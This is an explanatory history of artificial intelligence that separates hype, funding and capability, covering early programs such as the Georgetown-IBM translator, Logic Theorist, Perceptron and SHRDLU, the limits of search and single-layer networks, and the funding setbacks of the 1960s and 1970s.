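# Waves of hype and progress in artificial intelligence, from the 1950s to large language models

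## Hype, funding and progress told apart

A common complaint about artificial intelligence (AI) is that its progress is "herky-jerky", meaning that the field advances in bursts with slow years in between. People who make this complaint usually add that excitement and funding outpace the results each time and then decline.

Most popular histories of AI describe a cycle of boom and bust. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* mentions "AI's boom-and-bust cycle" in its subtitle, and an article in The Conversation traces the cycle back to the field's early days. An AI boom is a period in which expectations of AI and spending on it rise quickly. An AI winter, a phrase that dates from a 1984 conference panel, is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Neither definition refers to what AI systems can do, so research can keep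 producing results during a winter and produce few during a boom.

Some researchers also think progress stops and starts. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) writes that "Things work until they don't" and "Things don't work until they do", and uses steam power as his example. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712, but more than fifty years passed before a separate condenser made them efficient enough to drive factories. Steamships that could cross an ocean with a profitable cargo followed around 1838, and the steam turbine in 1884. By about 1900 people had stopped turning to steam to solve new problems, although steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity. Brooks thinks the learning methods behind today's AI may also stop solving new problems, but says nobody knows when.

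This argument about the pace of AI has a gap. Transport kept advancing after steam stalled because petrol engines and electric motors took over. Similarly, Brooks could be right about every method, and the field as a whole could still progress fairly smoothly if each new method arrived at about the time the old one stalled. Checking whether that has happened requires first deciding what to measure.

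### Three histories in one

The boom-and-bust story merges three histories: what people expected of AI, what resources went into it, and what it could do. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh points out that the best-known histories by AI insiders are organized around shifts in government funding. That may help explain the confusion, since readers can easily mistake the dates of funding changes for turning points in the science.

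Expectations are the promises of researchers and companies, the tone of press coverage, and people's forecasts. They can differ greatly from what the machines can do. The Conversation recounts a 1958 newspaper story that cited the US Navy as predicting that the Perceptron, an early learning machine, would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". *Between the Booms*, Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, describes the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, as having a crude camera of 400 pixels, a layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs.

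Expectations can also be too low. An expert panel that reviews the field every five years found that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

Resources are money, people, companies and equipment. Stanford HAI's annual compilation of statistics, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion for 2025, and global corporate investment more than doubled that year. The panel that Smith summarises calls the capital spending unprecedented in scale and speed, and links it to fears of a financial bubble.

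Money and people do not always move together, however. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, even though the country has led the world in investment. Conversely, Haigh found that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, during years that some accounts class as an AI winter.

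Capability is what AI systems can do, regardless of what people say about them or spend on them. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare systems over time. Stanford HAI reports that the best performance on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix real software faults, rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year. On OSWorld, which tests whether a system can carry out jobs on an ordinary computer, success rose from 12% to about 66%.

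In the same compilation, published in April 2026, the top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, and robots succeeded at just 12% of household tasks. Researchers call this unevenness between tasks at a given time the "jagged frontier". It is easily confused with herky-jerky progress, which is unevenness from year to year. A system could be very jagged and still improve at a steady rate on every task.

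Most news about AI mixes these histories. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and better weather forecasts, which are evidence about capability. She then turns to the "avalanche" of company blog posts and breathless media coverage, which is evidence about expectations. The news was also mixed in November 2026, when AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that the proof, together with a report on AI speeding up AI research, spooked many in the industry. Whether the proof is correct does not settle how far the alarm was justified.

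### How the machines work

Two broad approaches to AI have competed since the 1950s. In symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the late 1950s to the 1980s, programs manipulate symbols by rules that people have written. Its best-known commercial product was the expert system, which applies hundreds or thousands of rules taken from specialists. In machine learning, a program's behaviour is set from data rather than by hand-written rules.

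Two sentences that Haigh remembers from his student days show how symbolic AI and machine learning differ: "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". "Flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun phrase in the second. With the symbolic approach, a programmer has to encode the fact that fruit flies exist and time flies do not, along with every other fact that might be needed to interpret a sentence. A machine-learning program instead relies on how often sequences of words appear in a very large collection of text, and has no entry for fruit flies. It needs a great deal of data and compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system.

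A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple units, with connections of adjustable strength between them. During training, a program compares the network's output for an example with the right answer and changes the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over a great many examples. The Perceptron had only one layer of adjustable connections, which greatly limited the patterns it could recognise. More layers remove that limit but make it harder to work out which connections caused an error. Backpropagation, a procedure that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated in *Nature* in 1986, does this by passing the error backwards through the layers. The use of networks with many layers is called deep learning.

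A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained to predict text and then adapted to answer, reason and act. ChatGPT is the most familiar LLM product. "GPT" stands for Generative Pre-trained Transformer, and Communications of the ACM explains the terms. "Pre-trained" means that the same model can serve many purposes after one round of training on a huge body of text. The transformer is a network design from a 2017 paper by Google researchers. It was attractive because it let engineers spread training efficiently over many processors working in parallel.

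### When the histories part

The 1990s are the clearest case of interest in AI falling while its capabilities improved. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, and reached bottom only around 1999. Investors no longer wanted AI start-ups, and research grants became harder to get. Over the same years, the technology got better and went on sale. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built a Bell Labs neural network that read handwritten digits into its commercial cheque-reading machines. By the end of the decade, Dragon NaturallySpeaking could take dictation in continuous speech on a home computer, which had been well out of reach during the expert-systems boom.

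Labels explain some of this gap. IBM's researchers laid much of the groundwork for speech recognition, but the company did not class that work as AI. Companies that went on selling rule-based programs renamed them "business logic". The cheque readers and the dictation software worked whether or not their makers called them AI. Conference attendance therefore reflects the popularity of the name "AI" as well as the progress of the research.

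A smaller, more recent example dates from August 2025, when talk of a plateau was common. In an interview carried by the public radio station NSPR (2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport described a curve, published in 2020, that predicted how fast language models would improve as they were made larger. Newport said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had matched the curve, but that progress had become much slower some time after GPT-4. Eight months later, Stanford HAI listed as its first finding that AI capability "is not plateauing", and cited the software benchmark above as part of the evidence.

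The expert panel in Smith agrees with Newport that training ever larger models on ever more data is running into limits, and finds that the frontier has moved towards reasoning and using more compute when a model answers. One way of making progress did get harder, but the inference from this to a general slowdown was weak, and the benchmark results went against it.

### Two claims to test

"Herky-jerky" thus covers two claims, and either could be true without the other.

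The attention claim is that interest in AI and funding for it rise and fall sharply. Testing it requires yearly figures for such things as press mentions, conference attendance, society membership and investment. The claim holds if the figures show steep rises followed by steep falls, and is doubtful if they show mostly growth with an occasional pause. The result can depend heavily on which series is used, as SIGART's membership in the 1970s shows. It also helps to compare AI with neighbouring fields, because a fall in AI grants during general cuts to science funding is weak evidence about AI in particular.

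The capability claim is that AI improves in sudden jumps. Testing it requires scores on the same task over many years and a rule for what counts as a jump. The usual rule compares the jump with the earlier trend. If a score has been rising by *r* points a year and then jumps by *J* points, the jump is worth *J*/*r* years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a score had been rising by 2 points a year, a sudden gain of 30 points would be worth fifteen years of progress. A jump worth many years of progress is called a discontinuity.

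People looking at the same numbers may describe growth as sudden or steady, depending on the scale of the chart. According to Stanford HAI, the compute behind notable AI models has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, 1 unit becomes 3.3 after one year, 10.9 after two and about 36 after three. The third year adds about 25 units, compared with about 10 in the first two years together, even though the growth rate never changes. Plotted as plain amounts, this looks like a sudden take-off. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, it is a straight line.

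Benchmarks have a maximum score, so results flatten near the top even if the systems keep improving. Stanford HAI notes that many current benchmarks are reaching this point. Researchers then move to a harder test, on which scores start low again. Assessing the capability claim requires long, unbroken records of performance on a single task, and these are scarce as a result.

Forecasts of AI depend on whether capability, like attention, changes abruptly. If only attention does, the current mood is a poor guide to the technology, and extending the measured trend gives a better forecast. If capability does too, a few quiet years are weak evidence about the next few, and forecasts should allow for a wide range of outcomes.

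Forecasts can also be tested for calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Judging calibration takes a collection of forecasts, because an event with a 30% chance still happens fairly often, so a single outcome is weak evidence.

### Dates from 1956 to 2026

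The word after each year marks the history to which the event mainly belongs.

- 1956, expectations: a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches the field under John McCarthy's new name for it, "artificial intelligence".
- 1958, expectations: the press reports the US Navy's hopes for the Perceptron.
- 1966, resources: the ALPAC committee issues a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for it dries up.
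- 1973, resources: James Lighthill's report for Britain's Science Research Council opposes funding for ambitious work on machine intelligence.
- 1986, capability: the *Nature* paper on backpropagation appears, in the year that AI conference attendance peaks.
- 1987, resources: the market for specialised AI computers collapses, and an AI winter sets in.
- 1997, capability: IBM's Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov, 40 years after an IBM researcher's first chess program, as the Daily Monitor notes.
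- 2011, capability: IBM's Watson beats human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*.
- 2016, capability: AlphaGo defeats a leading Go professional, a milestone that Aalto University's *Milestones and AI Cycles* sets beside Deep Blue and Watson.
- 2017, capability: Google researchers publish the transformer.
- 2022, expectations: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and public attention surges.
- 2026, capability: AI produces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

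## How the first programs led to large promises, 1954 to 1970

The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a 1955 request for money to bring together people interested in thinking machines for the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, wrote the request with Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory.

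### The Dartmouth workshop

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) based the project on the conjecture that any feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". This conjecture was about what is possible in principle, and it could be true even if the work took centuries.

They made a bolder practical claim, that ten well-chosen scientists could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of four problems: getting machines to use language, to form concepts, to solve problems that only people could solve, and to improve themselves. Their seven topics included neural networks and the role of randomness in creativity. They also thought that people's inability to write good enough programs limited computers more than speed and memory did, which gave them reason to expect a lot from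 one summer.

McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. Morison called it "a modest gamble" and said his colleagues were reluctant to risk much on a field they found hard to grasp.

The workshop ran for about eight weeks from mid-June 1956, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history based largely on participants' notes. Ray Solomonoff, who was working on how machines could predict from past data, listed twenty people who came. Only he, McCarthy and Minsky stayed throughout, and between three and eight people attended on a typical day. On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about taking on chess as a joint project. Minsky was strongly against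 it, several others were lukewarm, and the group never agreed on a joint project. Ray Solomonoff wrote afterwards that he had met some interesting people and "got idea of how poor most thought in this field is".

In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that there was "no real joint work" and no report, and that people already working on AI mostly carried on as before. He could name two direct results. Minsky's idea of using diagrams to guide geometry proofs led to a theorem-proving program at IBM by 1959. McCarthy borrowed a way of handling lists of symbols from other participants and used it in Lisp, the programming language he began in 1958. Both were useful, but they fell far short of the advance the four had proposed. *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, an introduction to Minsky's 1960 survey of the field, also credits the meeting with separating AI from neighbouring fields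 and setting its main topics.

### Six rules for Russian

The demonstration that drew the most publicity took place at IBM's headquarters in New York on 7 January 1954, before artificial intelligence had its name. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English within seconds. Léon Dostert, a language scholar at Georgetown University who had set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials, organised the event with IBM. IBM reported in its press release, *701 Translator* (1954), that the machine had translated more than sixty sentences using a 250-word dictionary and six rules.

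The rules used code numbers in the dictionary. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, with the words reversed. *Mayor* had the code 110, which made the program look back for a word with the code 21. *Gyeneral* had that code, so the program printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule chose between meanings. The stem *ugl-* can begin a form of the word for "coal" or "angle", and the program picked one by checking a code on the ending that followed.

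Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, examined the rules and sentences in detail. The program had at most two English equivalents for any Russian item and could reorder only adjacent items. The sample contained no questions, negatives or compound sentences. Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes". With a larger dictionary, the program could have handled more sentences of the same kind.

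About twenty sentences dealt with other subjects, and the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for them. Journalists much preferred these sentences, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech," to the ones about potatoes. So the sentences that most impressed the public were the weakest evidence of how the system would handle new text.

Dostert told the audience that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out, but he predicted that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three years". Kenny (1954) reported both remarks in the Christian Science Monitor. IBM had its own reasons to welcome the attention, since it had put the 701 on the market the previous April and had sold twelve since then, as Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times.

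A second forecast shows more clearly how a small result led to a large promise. Dostert estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, as Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, a longer study. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 words, so the estimate allowed only about 17 times as many rules for 80 times the vocabulary. It assumed, with little reason, that most of the difficulty of grammar had already turned up in the first 250 words. A vocabulary of 250 words allows 62,500 possible pairs of neighbours and one of 20,000 allows 400 million, any of which might need a decision that the first six rules did not cover.

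Other translation researchers were dismissive. They disliked seeing research announced in newspapers, and they suspected that the computer had simply stored some of the sentences whole. Hutchins rejects the charge of outright fraud, at least for the chemistry sentences, but describes the demonstration as a showcase meant to attract funds. It did, but Georgetown received no official support for further research until June 1956, after Soviet researchers had built a similar prototype. The Central Intelligence Agency provided the money through a National Science Foundation grant. Within months, the enlarged Georgetown team examined the coding scheme from 1954 and abandoned it.

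### Proofs, checkers and pictures

The Logic Theorist could more plausibly be said to reason. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw designed it to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Early in 1956, Simon told students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas, though they had only worked through the program on paper. Shaw then had to fit it into the small memory of a computer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US Air Force.

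*Conjoined Twins*, a column by Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that the Logic Theorist treated a proof as a path through a branching tree, with each branch standing for a possible sequence of logical steps. Such trees grow very quickly. If ten steps are possible at every point, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps. The program therefore used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discard unpromising branches. If a heuristic cuts the ten options to two each time, only 32 sequences remain, though the proof may be among those discarded.

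The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. For one of them, Theorem 2.85, it found a new proof that was better than its designers had expected. This success was much harder to dismiss than the translation demonstration, because nobody had given the program the proofs beforehand. But the theorems were elementary, and they were written in a notation that left nothing to interpret.

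Arthur Samuel of IBM began his checkers (draughts) program in the early 1950s and kept returning to it for about twenty years. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how the program played against various opponents, including itself, and learned from its wins and losses. It aimed for intermediate goals that marked progress towards a winning position, and it was beating Samuel quite early on.

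That last fact impressed people and is probably the most important, since it answers the objection that a machine can do only what its programmer knows how to do. But it does not show that the program played very well. Experienced players complained that it had no sustained strategy, and in 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, beat it in all four of their correspondence games. He drew a fifth game, played over the board, and blamed the draw on playing hurriedly. When Samuel spoke at Dartmouth in 1956, Ray Solomonoff noted that Samuel's interest was in learning and "not so much in checkers".

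Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron also learned, but from pictures. Its camera produced images about as detailed as a 20-by-20 grid of dots. Each of its eight outputs multiplied the signals that reached it by adjustable weights, added the results, and switched on if the total was high enough. Training raised the weights on active signals when an output wrongly stayed off, and lowered them when it wrongly came on. Because each output was either on or off, the eight together could distinguish at most 256 kinds of picture.

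The 1958 newspaper predictions about the Perceptron came from the US Navy, which was paying for Rosenblatt's laboratory and so had a stake in the work. The publicity had some basis, because a procedure that learns from examples can in principle learn many things besides simple shapes, and most of today's AI descends from this line of work. But that took several more decades, and little in the 1950s machine suggested it would happen.

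### From one skill to intelligence in general

The argument for expecting much more was roughly that programs could now prove theorems and were starting to play chess, both of which require intelligence in people. The programs searched through possible steps and used rules of thumb to narrow the choice. Since this method is not specific to logic or chess, the argument went, it should work for other kinds of thinking once somebody supplied the right steps and rules.

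This was a reasonable belief in 1956. Computers that calculated rocket trajectories had turned out to handle words and logical symbols too, so it was natural to suppose that they could do more. With only a handful of programs in existence, nobody had much experience of search methods failing. Search is also general in form, since a half-finished proof, a position in a board game and a junction on a map all offer a choice of next steps, each leading to further choices. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute that was programming a robot called Shakey to plan its route published A*, a search method that soon became a standard way to find routes.

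The argument applies a fact about people to programs. Someone who plays good chess can almost certainly also hold a conversation and cross a road, so skill at chess is evidence of that person's other abilities. No one had shown that the same holds for programs, and Samuel's could only play checkers. The early tasks were also unusually well defined. McCarthy and his co-authors had called a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. A machine can check a logic proof or determine who has won a game of checkers, but no such test exists for the translation of a paragraph.

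Ray Solomonoff raised both points during the workshop. He doubted that what a machine learned about one system of logic would help it with trigonometry, and he remarked that ordinary language rarely has answers that are absolutely right or wrong. He wanted to work lightly on many easy problems to find out what they had in common, but most of the others preferred to study one hard problem in depth. In a later note, he gave one reason for this, the "demo to sponsor" problem: researchers needed hard problems to show that their techniques were useful. If he was right, the need for funding pushed researchers toward the kind of result that revealed least about general intelligence.

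Haigh's account suggests that his doubts were justified. Newell and Simon extended their techniques in a program called the General Problem Solver, but the results were disappointing. Later theorem provers were far more capable than the Logic Theorist, but they used different techniques, and their designers did not claim to be copying human thought. Chess programs that run on a phone can now beat grandmasters, also using methods quite unlike a person's. Researchers made real progress on each task, but it did not carry over to other tasks as the argument required. Meanwhile, a few celebrated demonstrations stayed in textbooks and classrooms for generations as apparent proof that it would. By 1961 Minsky was writing of an era that "intelligent problem-solving machines" might dominate.

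### Who paid

The Rockefeller Foundation's grant for the Dartmouth workshop was small, and it was the high point of the foundation's support for computer science. Larger sums came from the armed forces, which supplied about 80% of all federal spending on research and development in the 1950s. Newell and Simon began their collaboration at RAND with Air Force funding. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research both supported Minsky's early work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In Communications of the ACM, Haigh points out that these sums look small next to the military's other computing projects, such as the SAGE air defence network. AI received a small share of Cold War spending on computers, and its promises can explain only part of that money.

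In the 1960s the main sponsor of AI research was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new agency of the Defense Department. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. It funded groups it knew, without formal competitive review or specific deliverables. J. C. R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT and funded the university generously. He then went back there to run Project MAC, a large ARPA-funded project that included Minsky's group, and later returned to ARPA for a second term.

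Such loose funding worked well elsewhere in computing. ARPA ran its other computing research in the same way, and that research produced the beginnings of the internet, early computer graphics and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. But AI had few other sponsors. It needed the largest and most expensive computers, and for decades it produced little with clear commercial potential. Haigh concludes that the field's health depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that "spectacular success was just around the corner". An ARPA contract did not oblige a laboratory to deliver a thinking machine by a given date, so a researcher could make a large promise and face few consequences unless the sponsor later lost patience.

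### Whether "artificial intelligence" began as a brand

Haigh goes further and argues that "artificial intelligence" was a brand. In his view, researchers at a few elite institutions used it to tie their work to lofty goals, win support and strengthen their position within computer science. In *History of AI series in CACM*, a January 2025 message to fellow historians, he said the working title of a planned book was *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*.

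How the field drew its boundaries supports him. Much of what the Dartmouth proposal covered already existed under other names, such as cybernetics and automata theory. A* counts as AI, but Edsger Dijkstra's earlier, closely related route-finding method does not, and the main difference seems to be who invented it. McCarthy's recollections also support him. McCarthy and Shannon had been editing a collection of papers. Shannon wanted a modest title for it, and McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian, so he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" for the summer project. He also recalled that when he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, the response was enthusiasm, not "a blank stare".

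However, McCarthy gave reasons for the name other than raising money. He wrote that he wanted people to state the long-term goal openly, and according to Grace Solomonoff he also wanted to avoid cybernetics and its forceful founder, Norbert Wiener. McCarthy had an interest in the matter and was writing from memory, and he misremembered the request to the Rockefeller Foundation as $15,000. But the early funding record is also some evidence against the view that the name brought in the money. The first sponsor to see it paid about half of what McCarthy requested. Newell and Simon, who had the most impressive program at Dartmouth, kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years and did not lack support. Dostert and Rosenblatt got front-page coverage and government money for an "electronic brain" and a Perceptron.

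The brand thesis is therefore more convincing about the 1960s than about 1955, because by then AI had laboratories, courses and a regular sponsor to defend. It also doesn't settle whether the founders believed their own promises. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon spent their careers on AI, which suggests that they mostly did.

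## Why early methods stalled, and whether the 1970s were an AI winter

The search programs of the 1950s could handle short sequences of steps but not long ones. With 10 choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 10^20 of twenty. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would finish the five-step search in a tenth of a second, but the twenty-step search would take about three million years. Researchers call this growth in the number of sequences the combinatorial explosion.

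### Search that runs out of time

Faster computers help little. With 10 choices per step, a machine ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Doubling the length of a proof or plan squares the work, so a program could solve a small puzzle but fail on one that looked only slightly harder.

Researchers knew this from the start, so they used heuristics to discard unpromising options. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, explains why heuristics only postpone the explosion in the number of sequences. If a heuristic leaves 4 of the 10 options at each step, twenty steps give about a trillion sequences, which the same computer could check in under two weeks. Forty steps give about 10^24, which would take it some 38 billion years.

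In the 1970s, mathematicians explained this difficulty more rigorously. Many central problems in planning, reasoning and game playing turned out to be "NP-complete" or worse, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Roughly, a problem is NP-complete if a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case.

However, these results concern the worst cases, and many real problems are easier. The mathematician Jacob Schwartz, who ran the Defense Department's AI funding in the late 1980s, thought exhaustive search was infeasible even for the sliding puzzle with fifteen tiles, which has more than ten trillion arrangements. In 1996 Richard Korf and a co-author used what Nilsson describes as a better heuristic to find the shortest solutions to a set of puzzles with twenty-four tiles, which have about a trillion times as many arrangements.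 So the explosion ruled out general search with little knowledge of the problem, but search guided by such knowledge could still work.

### What a single layer cannot compute

Neural networks had a different limit. The simplest illustration is exclusive-or, a rule under which the output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit of the kind Rosenblatt used has weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ on its inputs and switches on when their weighted total exceeds a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive-or, it has to satisfy four conditions:

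- With both inputs off, the unit must stay off, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first input on, it must switch on, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- With only the second input on, it must switch on, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- With both inputs on, it must stay off, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* ≥ *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no weights satisfy all the conditions, and training cannot find any.

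An extra layer solves the problem. One unit switches on if at least one input is on, and another switches on only if both are. A final unit subtracts the second signal from the first and switches on if the result exceeds one half, so it computes exclusive-or.

Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published the best-known analysis of such limits, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. Their main theorems went well beyond exclusive-or. They studied machines in which fixed detectors each examine part of a picture and a single adjustable unit weighs the detectors' outputs. They proved that such a machine can determine whether the number of black dots is odd or even only if at least one detector examines every dot in the picture. They also proved that no such machine can determine in general whether a figure is all in one piece if each detector covers only a limited number of dots.

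These proofs were correct, but they did not apply to networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be fruitless, but said this was only their intuition. In 1969, researchers lacked a good way to train the extra layers.

Accounts differ on how much damage the book did. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a standard textbook's claim that funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing as a result. Nilsson doubts the book had that effect. Rosenblatt had turned to other topics well before 1969, and the success of heuristic programs had already drawn people away from neural networks in the mid-1960s, including Nilsson himself, who had published a book on the subject in 1965. The 1969 book may still have discouraged anyone who was thinking of going back.

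### Why SHRDLU did not scale

Symbolic AI, meanwhile, produced its most admired program, SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 doctoral thesis at MIT. It conversed in typed English about coloured blocks on a simulated table and moved them with a simulated robot arm. When Winograd asked for a big red block, the program worked out that it first had to clear a green one off the top. When he told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were three, it replied that it did not know which one he meant. After a particular pyramid had come up in the conversation, it took "the pyramid" to mean that one.

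SHRDLU did this by combining grammar with a complete model of the table. Grammar allows two readings of the command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box." Either the pyramid is already on the block and has to go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid has to go on top of it. SHRDLU could choose between them by checking the model for a blue pyramid on a block. It ran such checks while it was still analysing a sentence, which was possible because every word it knew referred to something in the model.

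Outside the blocks world no such list exists. A sentence about a restaurant or a court case may depend on facts that nobody has thought to write down. The task also gets harder as the list grows, because facts interact. Ten objects form 45 pairs, while 10,000 objects form about 50 million. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, made much the same objection in a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, published with several replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He greatly admired Winograd's thesis, but pointed out that slow conversation about a tabletop already required a large computer and very sophisticated programming. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to cover a much wider subject.

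MIT researchers called such simplified settings "microworlds". Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that they were attractive because a general program would run out of time and memory, while a small enough world kept the search manageable. Success in a microworld was therefore weak evidence about the real world, since the simplification had removed the main difficulty, the size of the search.

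Winograd came to agree. He later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even on its own subject. He left AI to study how people use computers. In a 2004 email that Nilsson quotes, he wrote of "fundamental gulfs" between how SHRDLU worked and whatever goes on in the brain.

Narrow language programs could still be useful. LUNAR, which William Woods and his colleagues built for NASA in the early 1970s, answered geologists' typed questions about the rocks that Apollo 11 brought back from the Moon. Its data were real but came from a catalogue with fixed headings. Computers could handle English about a small, tidy subject, but attempts to extend this to English in general failed.

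### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, had described this pattern several years before SHRDLU. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965, he argued that game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had each started with quick success on simple tasks and then slowed sharply.

Dreyfus argued that people do not play chess, understand language, or solve problems the way the programs did. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising and only then starts to calculate moves. A listener usually does not consider every meaning of an ambiguous sentence, because the situation makes one of them obvious. People also see which features of a problem matter before they have examined all of them. A program needed all of this spelled out as explicit facts and rules, and Dreyfus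 doubted that anyone could do that.

He also attacked the way researchers measured progress. By their standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, named this mistake the first-step fallacy. It is the assumption that success on an easy version of a task is a first step towards the full task, and that the rest requires only more of the same work. Dostert, for example, relied on this assumption when he forecast growth from the 250 words of the 1954 translation demonstration to 20,000.

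Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years. He guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time, but says he can't be confident of that. Dreyfus was largely right about general problem solving and translation over the following decade. Schwartz made the same complaint twenty years later, describing the history of AI as "very limited success in particular areas" followed by failure to reach the broader goals.

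Dreyfus was less successful at judging what machines could do than at describing how people think. He had been scornful of computer chess, and in 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him in a game. The programs that eventually defeated world champions still relied heavily on search, so a machine can outplay people by searching even if people do not play that way.

The first-step fallacy shows that early success is weak evidence that a method will reach its final goal, but it doesn't show that the method will fail. Rosenblatt's Perceptron was also a first step, and the line of research it belonged to eventually made a lot of progress. In 1965 nobody had a reliable way to distinguish it from a method that would stall.

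### Translation and military research lose support

Machine translation lost its funding first. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency sponsored a committee, ALPAC, to review the field. In 1966 it reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". Hutchins, whom Nilsson quotes, judged that the report brought "a virtual end" to the research in the United States for over a decade. The centre of research moved to Canada and Europe.

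One American project carried on. Petr Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown system, founded a company in 1968 to develop a translation program called Systran, and the US Air Force gave it a contract for Russian translation. Between 1976 and 1978 the intelligibility of Systran's output rose from 45% to 78%, on a measure where human translators score 98% or 99%. By the mid-1980s an editor could correct a page of Systran's output in twenty minutes, while translating the page from scratch took an hour. The ALPAC committee was right that good automatic translation was not close, but the technology kept improving even after American funders had mostly given up on it.

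The second setback was a law not aimed at AI. In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Defense Department to fund basic research only if the work was clearly and directly relevant to a particular military task. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, but Nilsson identifies the statute and the day it passed, so 1969 is more likely.

At first the amendment mostly created paperwork. Lawrence Roberts, who directed ARPA's computing office, later said he did not think he had dropped any projects because of it. His staff described the same research in terms of its possible military uses, and Congress kept funding it.

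The pressure became much stronger in the mid-1970s, after ARPA had added "Defense" to its name and become DARPA. Stephen Lukasik, the agency's director, wanted every proposal to have milestones. George Heilmeier, who succeeded him in 1975, wanted research on real military problems. That April, Licklider sent a worried email to the leaders of the AI laboratories. He wrote that the agency had spent more than $50 million on basic research over ten years, and that it was natural for a new director to ask what national defence had gained.

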